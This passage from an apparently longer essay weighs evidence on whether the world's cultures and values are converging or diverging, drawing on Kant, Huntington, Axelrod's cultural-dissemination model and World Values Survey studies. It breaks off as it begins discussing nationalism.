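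A milder example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members may not trade in those chemicals with countries outside the agreement, and every UN member has now joined. Most people would call this peaceful. The trade ban concerned only those chemicals, substitutes were available, and richer members paid into a fund to help poorer ones comply. All of these features would be harder to reproduce in a code on when governments may fight.

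The more a country would lose by refusing to join, the less voluntary its joining is. A country that would give up only a modest trade advantage still has a choice, but one that can't feed its people without trading with followers hardly has any, even if nobody uses force. Its signature would also be weak evidence of its values, and it might leave as soon as it found other suppliers.

Shunning would not stop an army either. To meet Bostrom's definition, the code's followers would have to be able to defeat any challenger, so the code would need rules about when they fight together and who commands them. If two followers claimed the same valley, each would expect the others to take his side, and someone would have to judge between them.

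## The opposing case: cultures stay different, and contact can widen the gap

Two peoples who claim the same valley may each want a judge who speaks their language and shares their religion. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant thought that every ruler would like to bring lasting peace by governing the whole world, but that nature uses differences of language and religion to stop peoples from merging under one ruler. These differences also breed hatred and supply pretexts for war. Kant still preferred them to a universal monarchy, which he expected to decline into despotism and then anarchy because he believed that laws grow weaker as a government's territory grows.

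Kant also expected that as culture advanced and peoples drew closer, they would reach "greater unity in principles" and eventually a peace that all of them accepted. He thought religious divisions were shallower than they looked, because he believed there was only one universally valid religion and the historical faiths were merely vehicles for it. He expected trade to help too, because governments that need money have a selfish reason to prevent wars.

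Both people who expect the world to unite and people who don't can therefore cite Kant. His claims are consistent because he expected peoples to agree on how to live side by side, not on a common ruler. The peace he hoped for depends on lively competition between separate peoples. He also thought that even a race of devils could set up a state, provided they were intelligent, because a well-designed constitution would make their selfish aims cancel out. If he was right, shared values matter less to political order than most advocates of convergence suppose.

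### Civilizations and rival kinds of modernity

The political scientist Samuel Huntington thought closer contact would often sharpen cultural differences, whereas Kant expected it to soften them. In *The Clash of Civilizations?*, Huntington (1993) predicted that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be between civilizations, which differ in religion, history, language and tradition. He defined a civilization as the broadest cultural group short of humanity itself. A village in southern Italy differs from one in the north, but both are Italian, and Italians and Germans are both European. Europeans and Chinese, in his view, have no larger culture in common. He argued that when people from different civilizations meet more often, they become more aware of what separates them. For example, he wrote that Americans resented Japanese investment far more than larger investments from Canada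 and Europe.

The wars in Yugoslavia, between Catholic Croats, Orthodox Serbs and Muslim Bosniaks, seemed to support his theory. But he also thought violence between Russians and Ukrainians was unlikely, because both are Slavic and mostly Orthodox. Russia's invasion of Ukraine counts against his theory, but it also counts against the idea that shared culture will unite the world, since two peoples with a great deal in common went to war over whether one of them should govern itself.

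The sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt made a subtler objection in *Multiple Modernities* (2000), rejecting the view, common in the 1950s, that industrial societies would all come to resemble one another. In *The Dialogue between Cultures or between Cultural Interpretations of Modernity* (2004), originally a speech in Brussels, he said that modernity and Westernisation are different. He said Western societies became modern first and remain the model others refer to, but others can build something different. INFLIBNET's teaching text, also titled *Multiple Modernities*, explains that on this view even fiercely anti-Western movements are modern and do not simply continue old traditions.

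Iran, for example, has a written constitution, a parliament and elections, all under a supreme religious leader. The sociologists of world society would cite the parliament as evidence that Iran follows a global model, while Eisenstadt could cite the religious leader as evidence that Iranians have developed their own. Both descriptions are accurate, but the differences matter more for a world authority because they concern who has the final say.

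### Wealth as water on a seed

A more recent theory, the seed theory, holds that prosperity itself can drive cultures apart. *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart*, by a researcher who studies China's farming regions, argues that money and technology give people choices, and people choose according to the values they already have. Modernization therefore sometimes acts like water on seeds, helping existing values grow, though many people expect it to weaken every traditional culture it reaches, whatever people there believe.

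Suppose two families each live in one crowded house because they can't afford anything else. When both grow rich, one buys a flat for each grown child and the other builds a bigger house for three generations. Their values already differed, but they couldn't act on the difference while they were poor. Inglehart and Welzel also argue that wealth frees people to choose, but they expect people to choose more independence. Under the seed theory, some will choose to stay close to their parents.

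The evidence comes from a comparison of southern China, where farmers grew rice, with the north, where they grew wheat. Rice needed more labour and coordination between neighbours, which may be why the south has tighter social norms, more extended families and more nepotism. Researchers built an index of collectivism from census figures on divorce, living alone, living with relatives and similar measures. In 1990 its correlation with rice farming was weak and not statistically significant. By 2020 it was stronger and significant, even though farming had employed less than half of China's workers since 2003.

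Northern and southern China have the same government, so rivalry between governments can't easily explain the result. Some observers blame such rivalry for the world's growing differences, citing politicians such as Russia's, who promote family values against the liberal West.

However, the correlation can strengthen without the gap widening if other causes of variation between provinces have faded. Living arrangements depend on jobs and housing as well as values. Many young Chinese have moved to distant cities for work, and their parents may live alone without wanting to. The theory is also rather flexible, since it says only that modernization *sometimes* strengthens values a culture already holds. To test it, researchers would have to predict which values will strengthen and where.

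Cultures can grow further apart even when they change in the same direction. The essay accepts that small languages are dying out and that divorce and living alone become more common as countries modernize. But if two regions started with the same divorce rate, and it doubled in one and quadrupled in the other, a gap would open between them.

The theories make different forecasts about what surveys will find as countries grow richer and have more to do with one another.

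| Theory | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Modernization theory | Values move in broadly the same direction as countries develop, though gaps between countries may remain |
| Kant | Peoples agree more on the principles of living together, while languages and faiths stay distinct |
| Huntington | Gaps between civilizations stay wide or grow, and countries within one civilization resemble each other |
| Eisenstadt | Institutions look alike, but people disagree about what they are for |
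| Seed theory | Gaps grow with wealth, along old cultural lines |

Huntington's forecast and the seed theory's are easy to confuse because both predict lasting regional differences. One way to tell them apart is to look at countries that have grown richer without much more foreign contact, or have had much more contact without growing richer. Eisenstadt's forecast is the hardest to refute, since almost any two countries will disagree about something.

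### Axelrod's villages

People who meet also borrow from one another, and it is natural to expect this borrowing to wear their differences away. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, in *The Complexity of Cooperation* (1997), used a computer model to show that it need not. His model has 100 villages on a grid of ten by ten. Each village has a culture made up of five features, such as language or style of dress, and each feature has ten possible traits, written as digits. The computer gives every village a random culture and then repeats three steps:

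1. Pick a village at random, and pick one of its neighbours to the north, south, east or west.
2. Let the two interact with a probability equal to the share of features on which they already match.
3. If they interact, choose a feature on which they differ and have the first village copy its neighbour's trait.

A village with culture 82330 and a neighbour with 67730 match on the last two of five features, so they have a 40% chance of interacting. If the first village copies the neighbour's first trait, its culture becomes 62330, and their chance of interacting rises to 60%. Villages with nothing in common never interact. The process stops when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different.

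A division can arise among just three villages in a row, each with three features. Suppose the middle village copies from the western one twice.

| Stage | West | Middle | East | West and middle share | Middle and east share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 111 | 122 | 332 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Middle copies west's third trait | 111 | 121 | 332 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Middle copies west's second trait | 111 | 111 | 332 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

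By becoming more like the west, the middle village lost the only trait it shared with the east. Those two villages can never interact again, so the division is permanent, even though it arose by chance. If the middle village had copied the second trait first, it would have become 112 and could still have exchanged traits with the east, and all three villages might have ended up the same.

Each interaction makes two villages more alike, but the rule takes no account of the copying village's other neighbours. Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues proved in *Global culture* that when villages stand in a line, the total number of matches between neighbours never falls, because each interaction adds one match on one side and removes at most one on the other. In the example, the total rises from two to three even though the row splits in two.

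### How many cultures survive

In 100 runs with Axelrod's standard settings, the median number of surviving regions was three. A single culture took over the whole grid in 14% of the runs, and more than six regions survived in 10%. The outcome depends heavily on how likely neighbours are to have something in common at the start. If each feature has *q* traits and there are *F* features, two random villages share nothing with probability

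(1 − 1/*q*)^*F*

| Features | Traits per feature | Chance that neighbours start with nothing in common | Average number of surviving regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 59% | 3.2 |
| 5 | 15 | 71% | 20.0 |
| 10 | 15 | 50% | 1.4 |
| 15 | 15 | 36% | 1.2 |

More traits per feature therefore preserve differences, while more features help to remove them, because each is another thing two peoples might share. For example, two peoples who differ in language and religion may both play cricket.

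Wider contact also reduces diversity in Axelrod's model. Averaged over nine kinds of culture, 3.4 cultural regions survived when each village had four neighbours, and 1.5 when it had twelve. Axelrod expected random long-distance links to remove most differences. But he thought people online would mostly choose to talk to others like themselves, and so could form like-minded groups that have little contact with one another.

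Beyond a certain size, larger grids end with fewer surviving regions. With five features and fifteen traits, the number peaks at about 23 on a 12-by-12 grid, then falls to about six at 50 by 50 and two at 100 by 100. In one run on the largest grid, one region held a single village and the other held the remaining 9,999. Large grids take much longer to settle, so a trait from far away has more time to reach a border and give the villages on either side something in common.

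This makes it harder to cite the model as evidence that a world of eight billion people will stay diverse. It also conflicts with the one relevant study Axelrod could find, in which larger Solomon Islands had more languages. However, large populations do stay divided if each feature has enough traits. In simulations with ten features, Klemm and colleagues found that no culture dominated once there were more than about 50 traits per feature. *The Axelrod model for the dissemination of culture revisited* (Lanchier, 2012) proved that villages in a line also stay highly fragmented when traits sufficiently outnumber features.

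### Random change

Real people also invent things, mishear each other and change their minds for no obvious reason. When Klemm and colleagues let villages occasionally change a trait at random, divisions that had looked permanent broke down. A random change could give two completely different neighbours a trait in common, and they then began to copy each other. When these changes were rare, the grid ended up with one culture most of the time.

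Frequent changes have the opposite effect, because new differences appear before the old ones have disappeared. For *N* villages, Klemm and colleagues estimated that the balance tips when the chance of a random change at each step is about

1/(*N* ln *N*)

For 10,000 villages this is about one in 92,000. For eight billion people it would be about one in 180 billion, so on this model any realistic amount of random change would keep humanity diverse. But that diversity would not resemble Huntington's civilizations. Flache and Macy (2008), in *Local Convergence and Global Diversity*, point out that, with 10,000 agents, raising the rate from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 turns a single culture into many nearly isolated individuals. Large, distinct groups exist only in the narrow range between those two rates.

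Klemm and colleagues also found much the same pattern when villages copied their neighbours regardless of similarity. So once the model includes random change, Axelrod's explanation accounts for little of the diversity.

Flache and Macy fix the model by letting several neighbours influence a village at once. A single village that differs from its neighbours can no longer convert them one by one, and the local majority soon pulls it back. Distinct regions then survive under a much wider range of random change, and larger populations have more of them, as one would expect. This seems more realistic, since a person who changes religion, for example, has to face a whole family.

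*What sustains cultural diversity and what undermines it?* reports that opinions that vary by degree also undermine diversity, even without random change, because two people have nothing in common only if they are at opposite extremes. Diversity can survive if people ignore anyone too different from themselves, but with random change added, they would have to ignore almost everyone who wasn't nearly identical to them.

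Campos, Reia and Fontanari (2025) reached a different result in *Non-equilibrium phase transition and cultural drift in the continuous-trait Axelrod model*, which places traits on a scale from 0 to 1. Villages in their model treat two traits as the same if they are close enough and as completely different otherwise. When villages copy with small errors, large populations stay fragmented and keep changing. Whether the model predicts unity or division therefore depends on how people respond to moderate disagreement.

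### When everyone hears the same broadcast

González-Avella, Cosenza and colleagues (2007), in *Information Feedback and Mass Media Effects in Cultural Dynamics*, added a mass-media broadcaster that acts as a fifth neighbour to every village and repeats the most common trait for each feature. A weak broadcast reduced diversity. But when villages gave the broadcast enough weight, they split into many cultures, even though they all heard the same message. This happened under settings that would otherwise have produced a single culture. Local media that repeated the views of each neighbourhood removed differences better than a global broadcaster.

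Peres and Fontanari (2011), in *The media effect in Axelrod's model explained*, give a simple reason why a broadcast can fail to unify cultures. A village that shares no traits with the broadcast can't learn from it. With five features and five traits, about a third of villages start out sharing nothing with a randomly chosen message. Their neighbours could pass on traits picked up from the broadcast, but the more villages listen to the broadcaster, the less they talk to one another.

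The word "diversity" is slightly misleading here, because in every run the largest region had the broadcaster's culture and contained more villages than all the others combined. In large grids, the other regions averaged about three villages each. A world like that would have one dominant culture and many small holdout groups, which might trouble a world government less than two equal blocs would.

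*Revisiting the effect of external fields in Axelrod's model of social dynamics* (2012) reports that if villages would have stayed divided anyway, a broadcast reduces the number of regions but does not unite them, however strong it is. But Rodríguez, del Castillo-Mussot and Vázquez (2008), in *Induced cultural globalization by an external vector field*, found that a broadcast that has something in common with everyone produces a single culture once people trust it enough. If they trust it too little, they tend to align against it. A preacher who begins with what listeners already believe may therefore convert people whom a louder preacher can't.

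### What the villages lack

Researchers have also replaced the fixed copying rule with language models. In *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026), an AI system designed and ran a simulation with 100 language-model agents on a ten-by-ten grid. The share of clusters with four or more agents rose from zero to 38% over 100 rounds, and several cultures coexisted at the end. Axelrod's villages all converged with the same numbers of features and traits. But his standard run took about 800 events per village to settle, so the simulation may have ended too early for the agents to converge. The models' training data probably also included descriptions of Axelrod's work.

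Axelrod's villages have no governments, armies or schools, and they lose nothing by changing their ways. A reviewer for the *American Political Science Review* complained that "politics are absent". The villages also never change in order to differ from a neighbour, which Huntington expects people to do. Their starting cultures are random, whereas in real societies a person's religion often predicts their language or food.

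The end state is also unrealistic, because neighbouring countries almost always have something in common, even if only football and mobile phones, and in the basic model that is enough for them to keep influencing each other. The model therefore shows that local borrowing doesn't have to unite the world, but we can't use it to predict how many cultures will survive.

Above all, the model treats every feature alike. The colour of people's belts, one of Axelrod's examples, counts as much as their religion. The model also treats any shared trait as common ground. If a village copied its neighbour's belief that "the valley belongs to us", the model would count the two as more alike, even though both would now claim the same land.

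## Have values become more alike? The survey evidence

Axelrod's model does not show whether real peoples are growing more alike. The best evidence comes from the World Values Survey (WVS), which Ronald Inglehart founded. Since 1981 its teams have surveyed people in more than 120 countries, which together hold almost 90% of the world's population, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*. They return roughly every five years, in rounds called waves, and question a new representative sample each time.

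The list of countries surveyed changes from wave to wave, partly because national teams have to raise their own money. The World Values Survey's (2025) call for new investigators lists raising funds for the fieldwork among their duties.

### Two dimensions of values

Many of the answers are correlated. In countries where most people say that God is very important in their lives, people also tend to want obedient children, feel great pride in their nation and disapprove of abortion. Inglehart treated these answers as one end of a dimension that runs from traditional to secular-rational values. His second dimension runs from survival to self-expression. People at the survival end put economic and physical security first, while people at the self-expression end care more about tolerance, gender equality and having a say in decisions. Ten questions are enough to place a country on both dimensions.

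These two dimensions accounted for over half of the variation between countries on more than twenty questions about politics, work, sex and other matters, according to *Exploring the Unknown* (2011). Researchers found the same two dimensions when they repeated the analysis with 23 more countries. Countries' positions relative to one another also change little from one survey wave to the next. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) cites correlations of 0.92 and 0.95 between successive waves, where 1 would mean that every country's score could be predicted exactly from its previous one.

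High correlations like these show only that the countries remain in much the same order, with gaps of much the same relative size. They are often taken to mean that national differences are stable, but the correlation would be 1 even if every gap had doubled.

### Forty questions in 76 countries

The largest study to measure the gaps between countries' values appeared in 2024. It uses answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave to the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. The survey has asked roughly a thousand questions over the years, most of them in only a few waves. The researchers chose 40 that appeared in all seven waves and concern values in a broad sense, such as whether cheating on taxes can be justified, how much confidence people have in churches, and what children should learn at home.

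They first put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, using the formula

(answer − lowest possible answer) ÷ (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

On a scale from 1 to 10, an answer of 4 becomes 3/9, or 0.33. They then averaged the answers within each country and calculated two things:

- **Value variation** belongs to a question. It is the standard deviation of the countries' averages, a measure of how widely they are spread. If it rises, countries are diverging on that question.
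- **Value distinctiveness** belongs to a country. It is the distance between the country's average and the median country's average, taken over all 40 questions. On the importance of teaching children hard work, for example, Albania scored 0.57 in one wave when the median was 0.55, so that question contributed a distance of 0.02.

Both measures rose over time. Countries diverged on 27 of the 40 questions. Between the first wave and the last, variation increased by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Thomas Talhelm's *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (2026), a later statement of the seed theory, reports a 28% increase across all 40 questions.

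The seven questions on which countries diverged fastest were about homosexuality, euthanasia, children's obedience, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion. All seven are closely related to what the political scientist Christian Welzel calls emancipative values, which favour individual freedom and tolerance over obedience to the group. The more closely a question was related to these values, the faster countries tended to diverge on it. Whether a question separated religious from secular people made no significant difference to how fast countries diverged.

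The researchers illustrate the pattern with two pairs of countries. The figures for Australia and Pakistan come from each country's first and last surveys, and those for Canada and Hong Kong are from around 2000 and 2020.

| Question | Change in each country | Gap at first | Gap at last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children should learn obedience | Australia 39% to 18%, Pakistan 32% to 49% | 7 points | 31 points |
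| Divorce is justifiable (0 to 1) | Australia 0.45 to 0.74, Pakistan 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Homosexuality is justifiable (0 to 1) | Canada 0.49 to 0.74, Hong Kong 0.29 to 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Children should learn responsibility | Canada 53% to 47%, Hong Kong 19% to 52% | 34 points | 5 points |

On obedience, Australians and Pakistanis moved in opposite directions from similar starting points. On divorce, they were already far apart when the surveys began, so that row shows an existing difference growing. The last row shows convergence, because Hong Kong and Canada ended up almost the same on responsibility. Talhelm nevertheless cites it as a sign that the two have different cultural seeds, because growing wealth went with a big rise in one and a slight fall in the other.

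Canada and Hong Kong both roughly doubled their income per person in those twenty years, from about $25,000 to $50,000. Countries with similar incomes tended to have similar values throughout the period. But wealth was clearly linked to unusual values only in Europe. The researchers found no significant link in Asia or Africa, though they had data on fewer countries there.

Geographic closeness now predicts more strongly whether countries share values. Its standardised effect, where 0 means no relation, rose from 0.16 in the first survey wave to 0.35 in the seventh. Countries with similar religions also have more similar values, even after allowing for wealth and location. So neighbouring countries have been growing more alike while the world's regions grow apart. This is close to what Huntington expected, although the study measures only values and not conflict over them.

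### How large the change is

The divergence is smaller than the percentages suggest. Averaged over all 40 questions, variation rose by 0.004 per wave on the scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.024 over the six steps from the first wave to the seventh. On a scale from 0 to 100, that means the typical spread between countries grew by two or three points in forty years. Time had a standardised effect of 0.17 on variation and only 0.05 on distinctiveness. Both effects are statistically significant, meaning they are unlikely to be chance, but they are small.

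The percentages also start from a small sample, because the study's analysis of which countries resemble each other included only 11 countries from the first wave, compared with 52 from the last. Adding countries with unusual values to a survey makes the world look more varied even if nobody has changed their mind. To check for this, the researchers repeated their tests on the 54 countries that took part in at least three waves, the 32 in at least four and the 18 in at least five. The estimated rise was the same each time, so the added countries can't explain all of it.

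Their strictest test used 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries had more distinctive values in the 2000s than in the 1990s. Distinctiveness then fell slightly between the 2000s and the 2010s, a drop that could easily be due to chance. On the seven questions that diverged most, the spread widened clearly over the first five waves and then levelled off. The researchers think divergence slowed gradually rather than stopping at a particular moment. The clearest evidence of divergence therefore dates from about twenty years ago.

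Another limit is that the study gives every country equal weight, whatever its population. Uruguay counts as much as India, which has about 400 times as many people. Equal weighting makes sense for comparing national cultures, but if a large country's values moved towards those of the rest of the world, much of humanity could become more alike with little change in these measures.

A widening gap in values on divorce, abortion and child-rearing would not rule out Wendt's world state, which could leave these subjects to each country. The gap becomes a serious obstacle if some members want the world authority to enforce their views on them everywhere, for instance as a matter of human rights.

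### Moving together and drawing apart

Much of the apparent conflict between studies disappears once we separate the direction of change from the size of the gaps. Suppose that 50% of people in country A accept divorce, 40% in B and 30% in C. Twenty years later the average has risen from 40% to 60%. It could have got there in any of these ways:

| | At first | All rise equally | The leader rises fastest | The others catch up |
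|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 50% | 70% | 80% | 65% |
| Country B | 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Country C | 30% | 50% | 40% | 55% |
| Average | 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 10 | 20 | 5 |

In all three cases, every country becomes more accepting, the countries stay in the same order, and the correlation between the old and new figures is 1. But the spread stays the same in the first case, doubles in the second and halves in the third. A researcher who reported only the average, or only the correlation, couldn't tell the three cases apart.

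Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, describe something like the first case. In three survey waves covering 65 societies and three-quarters of the world's population, they found "massive cultural change" and lasting differences between cultural traditions, a pattern they called "parallel trajectories" (quoted in Talhelm). They doubted that modernization would produce a uniform world culture in the foreseeable future.

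Santos, Varnum and Grossmann (2017), in *Global Increases in Individualism*, analysed 51 years of data on individualistic practices and values in 78 countries. They estimate that individualism has risen by about 12% worldwide since 1960, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Individualistic Practices and Values Increasing Around the World*. Individualistic practices became notably more common in 34 of 41 countries and substantially less common in only four: Cameroon, Malawi, Malaysia and Mali. Individualistic values became more common in 39 of 53 countries. But the researchers add that differences between cultures "remain sizable".

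A study by Beugelsdijk and Welzel goes further back by comparing people born at different times in more than 100 countries. According to Hofstede's *Cultures change. So what?*, it found that individualism rose across the twentieth century. This method assumes that a generation's values stay fairly steady as it ages. If people become less individualistic as they grow old, part of the apparent rise would reflect the usual difference between young and old rather than a change over the century.

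Talhelm compares the 2024 study with the work on individualism, noting that the 2024 study used more survey waves and 40 questions, while Santos and colleagues used five. This is a good reason to trust the 2024 study more on how varied the world's values are, but it doesn't cast doubt on the rise in individualism, because the extra questions measure other things. Most countries could be growing more individualistic, with the richest Western ones doing so fastest.

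### Why the choice of questions matters

Some researchers do find convergence, at least on some subjects. Kaasa and Minkov (2020), in *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?*, picked 18 countries to represent the world's cultures in a balanced way and compared surveys from 1995–1998 with others from 2010–2014. They found a general shift towards the values of rich Western countries, but three different patterns in the gaps:

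| Subject | Gaps between countries |
|---|---|
| Qualities parents want in their children, such as independence or obedience | Shrank |
| The morality of homosexuality, abortion, divorce and suicide | Grew |
| The importance of religion, work, family, friends and leisure | Stayed about the same |

Kaasa and Minkov conclude that there is no single answer to whether values are converging. Their second row matches the 2024 study, so moral views about sex, marriage and death are the best-supported case of divergence. Acceptance of homosexuality grew overall in their sample too, so here again countries moved the same way at different speeds.

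The two studies seem to contradict each other on children's obedience. Kaasa and Minkov mention the shift away from obedience as part of the convergence, whereas the larger study lists obedience among the seven questions with the fastest divergence. The studies cover different countries, and the larger one begins more than a decade earlier and ends almost a decade later. In a sample of only 18 countries, a few like Pakistan could change the result.

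Interviewers show people a list of qualities and ask them to choose up to five, but Kulisch, Domínguez Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents*, note that the limit was not always the same. If interviewers in one country let people choose seven, every quality will look more popular there, and the country's values will seem unusual even if they aren't. The 2024 study dropped 20,380 people who had picked more than five, about 5% of the total, and its results were the same with or without them, so this flaw probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

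Talhelm suggests a rule for when to expect each pattern. Money directly limits some behaviour. A woman who earns her own wage can afford to leave a violent husband, and a young man with a good salary can afford to live alone. Growing wealth should therefore have similar effects on divorce and household size almost anywhere. But people can believe in God or admire obedience whatever their income, so wealth leaves more room for cultures to diverge on these subjects. The rule would explain why the trend is more uniform in studies that include behaviour. Talhelm offers it as a guess to test once there are enough studies to compare. It doesn't explain why Kaasa and Minkov found shrinking gaps in what parents want in their children.

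The choice of countries can affect the result as much as the choice of questions. Neighbouring countries have been growing more alike in their values, so a researcher who studied only one region could find convergence in the same decades in which a worldwide sample shows divergence.

Even economic convergence depends on how one measures it. Talhelm notes that income per person grew by 1,255% in Vietnam and 255% in the United Kingdom from 1990 to 2024, so Vietnam was catching up by growth rate. But income per person rose by $43,566 in the United Kingdom and $15,176 in Vietnam, so the gap in dollars widened. Someone who thinks values depend on absolute income could say modernization theory never predicted convergence for these two countries. Talhelm answers that the first few thousand dollars probably change a life more than the next few thousand, and that schooling and city living have also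 become more equal across the world.

### Rules that nearly everyone accepts

Anthropologists have found much more agreement on more basic rules. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues searched ethnographers' descriptions of 60 societies for seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting other people's property. People considered the behaviour good in 961 of the 962 cases where the researchers could tell what they thought of it. The exception was Chuuk, in Micronesia, where openly stealing from others could earn admiration as a show of dominance.

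This is not evidence of convergence, since the study doesn't follow societies over time and these rules are probably very old. Societies that accept the same rules can also rank them differently. When a man's cousin applies for a job in his office, for example, helping relatives and dividing things fairly may require opposite decisions.

The content of the seven rules is a bigger obstacle to world unity than how societies rank them. Several of the rules require people to help their own relatives and their own group. Two peoples who both admire bravery and loyalty share a moral code, but those shared values make them better at fighting each other. A world authority would need people to count outsiders as part of their group, and none of the seven rules requires that.

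### Disagreement within countries

National averages can hide large disagreements among citizens. Suppose a survey scores answers about divorce from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable). A country where half the people answer 0 and half answer 1 has the same average as a country where everyone answers 0.5.

The 2024 study also measured how far people's values were from their own country's average. Disagreement rose in some countries and fell in others, with no general trend. But countries whose citizens agreed more tended to be further from the rest of the world. Swedes and Norwegians largely agree on emancipative values, while Chinese and Ghanaians largely agree on different ones. India and South Africa look closer to the world's median, partly because their citizens' differences cancel out in the average.

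Economic development may strengthen this kind of national consensus. *Economic Development and Modernization in Africa Homogenize National Cultures*, by Minkov, Kaasa and Welzel, compared 85 African ethnic and language groups and found that development makes the culture within each country more uniform. Ghana's peoples could thus become more like one another without becoming more like Kenya's. That would help each country act as one, and could make its citizens more attached to having their own government.

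Education, however, seems to bring some people's values closer to those of the West. Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna analysed nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries and found that more educated people had values closer to those of Americans and Western Europeans, according to the London School of Economics. Russian graduates were much closer to Americans in their values than Russians with little schooling, who were very distant. Higher education did not bring people's values closer to those of China, Russia or India.

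This finding offers some support for Hanson's claim that the world's elites form a single culture, which otherwise fits badly with growing differences between nations. His *World Value Drift* discusses those differences, and the cultural drift he worries about, in which harmful customs go unchecked, can happen whether nations move apart or together. He could say that national surveys mostly capture ordinary people rather than elites. But educated people can be closer to Americans than their less educated neighbours are and still disagree with Americans, and Inglehart and Welzel found that graduates' values still reflected their own countries. National averages have also moved apart since 1981, even though schooling has spread enormously.

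Growing differences ought to be partly welcome to Hanson in any case, since he complains that the world has too few cultures to compare.

Citizens can also think badly of one another without having very different values. *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Cooperman, 2026) found that, among people surveyed in 25 countries, Americans were the most likely to judge their compatriots' morals bad, at 53%. The United States has had one government for more than two centuries, so an existing political union can evidently survive a great deal of moral disapproval among its citizens. But people who felt that way might not agree to form a union in the first place.

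### Has the divergence stopped?

The levelling-off after about 2005 could mean that the world's differences have settled at a higher level, or it could be the halfway point of a long convergence. For example, if acceptance of divorce rises steadily from 10% to 90% over forty years in two countries, but the second starts twenty years later, the gap between them grows for twenty years, stays at 40 percentage points for the next twenty, and closes over the last twenty.

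| Year | First country | Second country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 20 | 50% | 10% | 40 |
| 40 | 90% | 50% | 40 |
| 60 | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The gap grows for twenty years, holds steady for another twenty and then disappears. Anyone who saw only the first forty years would see divergence followed by a plateau, which is roughly what the WVS shows.

This explanation works only if support for emancipative values is already rising in the latecomer countries while it levels off in the leading ones. The 2024 study shows little sign of this. On the seven questions with the fastest divergence, average support rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but stayed about the same in Asia and Africa. Pakistanis came to value obedience more. If support levels off in the leading countries because hardly anyone is left to persuade, and doesn't rise in the others, the gap between them will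 be permanent.

A newer analysis gives somewhat more support to the idea of catching up. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) traced how 40 countries had moved on Inglehart's two dimensions between about 1999 and 2023, as a first step in testing whether language models understand how cultures change. Nearly all of the countries, including many outside the West, had moved towards secular and self-expression values.

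The drift was far from steady, though. For each country, Daryani and colleagues divided the straight-line distance between its first and last positions by the total distance it travelled. A result of 1 means the country never changed direction, and a result near 0 means it ended about where it began. They allowed for sampling error by recalculating each path 2,000 times with randomly redrawn respondents.

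| Path | Number of countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly in one direction | 10 | Germany, Brazil, Thailand, Turkey |
| Doubled back | 6 | India, Indonesia, Japan, Zimbabwe |
| Hardly moved | 4 | Russia, Colombia |
| Too uncertain to classify | 20 | China, Pakistan, the United States |

Even after four decades of surveys, half of the countries fall into the last group. Most of the 40 had been surveyed only three times in this period, which is too few to show a trend reliably. The classification also depended on the choice of measure. Vietnam seemed to reverse direction on Inglehart's map, but its path was almost perfectly straight on Welzel's indices, which use different questions, so Daryani and colleagues moved it to the uncertain group. They didn't test whether the gaps between countries had grown or shrunk since the plateau began.

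The next test will come from the eighth wave, which began in January 2024, with more than 80 countries planned and fieldwork continuing into 2026. Work published in 2026, including that of Kulisch and colleagues and Daryani and colleagues, still uses no data later than the seventh wave. That wave's final update, in April 2024, added India's 2023 survey, according to the European Values Study, a sister project. Eighth-wave results are arriving one country at a time. The Greek organisation diaNEOsis has published results for Greece, from interviews in spring 2025, and will compare them with other countries' results as they come out. The British team received its funding for a survey in 2026, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's.

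Nobody seems to have published a comparison across countries yet, so it is unknown whether the plateau has held. The data should allow a fair test, because the survey's organisers planned to repeat about 150 of the old questions, according to the World Values Survey Association's *New Topics for Inclusion into the World Values Survey-8 (2023-2026) Questionnaire*. Australia and Pakistan are both listed as taking part. If people in Asia and Africa have begun to change their views on divorce and obedience, the plateau will look more like a halfway point.

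## Is nationalism reviving, and would people accept a world authority?

Australians and Pakistanis could come to agree about divorce and obedience and still want separate governments. Nationalism, the view that one's nation should govern itself and come first, could therefore prevent a world union even if values converged. Predictions that nationalism will fade have a poor record. Bieber (2018) recalls in *Is nationalism on the rise?* that the historian Eric Hobsbawm thought in the 1980s that it was dying out. Within a few years, Yugoslavia had broken up in civil war.

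People now more often say that nationalism is reviving. They may mean that ordinary people feel more strongly about their nation, that more people vote for nationalist parties, or that governments have become less willing to share decisions. Any of these can happen without the others, and the evidence of change is much better for votes and policy than for feeling.

### What people feel about their nation

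The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), in which research teams put the same questions to people in many countries, has asked about national identity in four rounds since 1995. Coenders, Lubbers and Scheepers (2020), in *Nationalism in Europe*, analysed the 1995, 2003 and 2013 rounds in 20 European countries. They measured how far people agreed with three statements:

- They would rather be citizens of their own country than of any other.
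- The world would be better if foreigners were more like their compatriots.
- People should support their country even when it is in the wrong.

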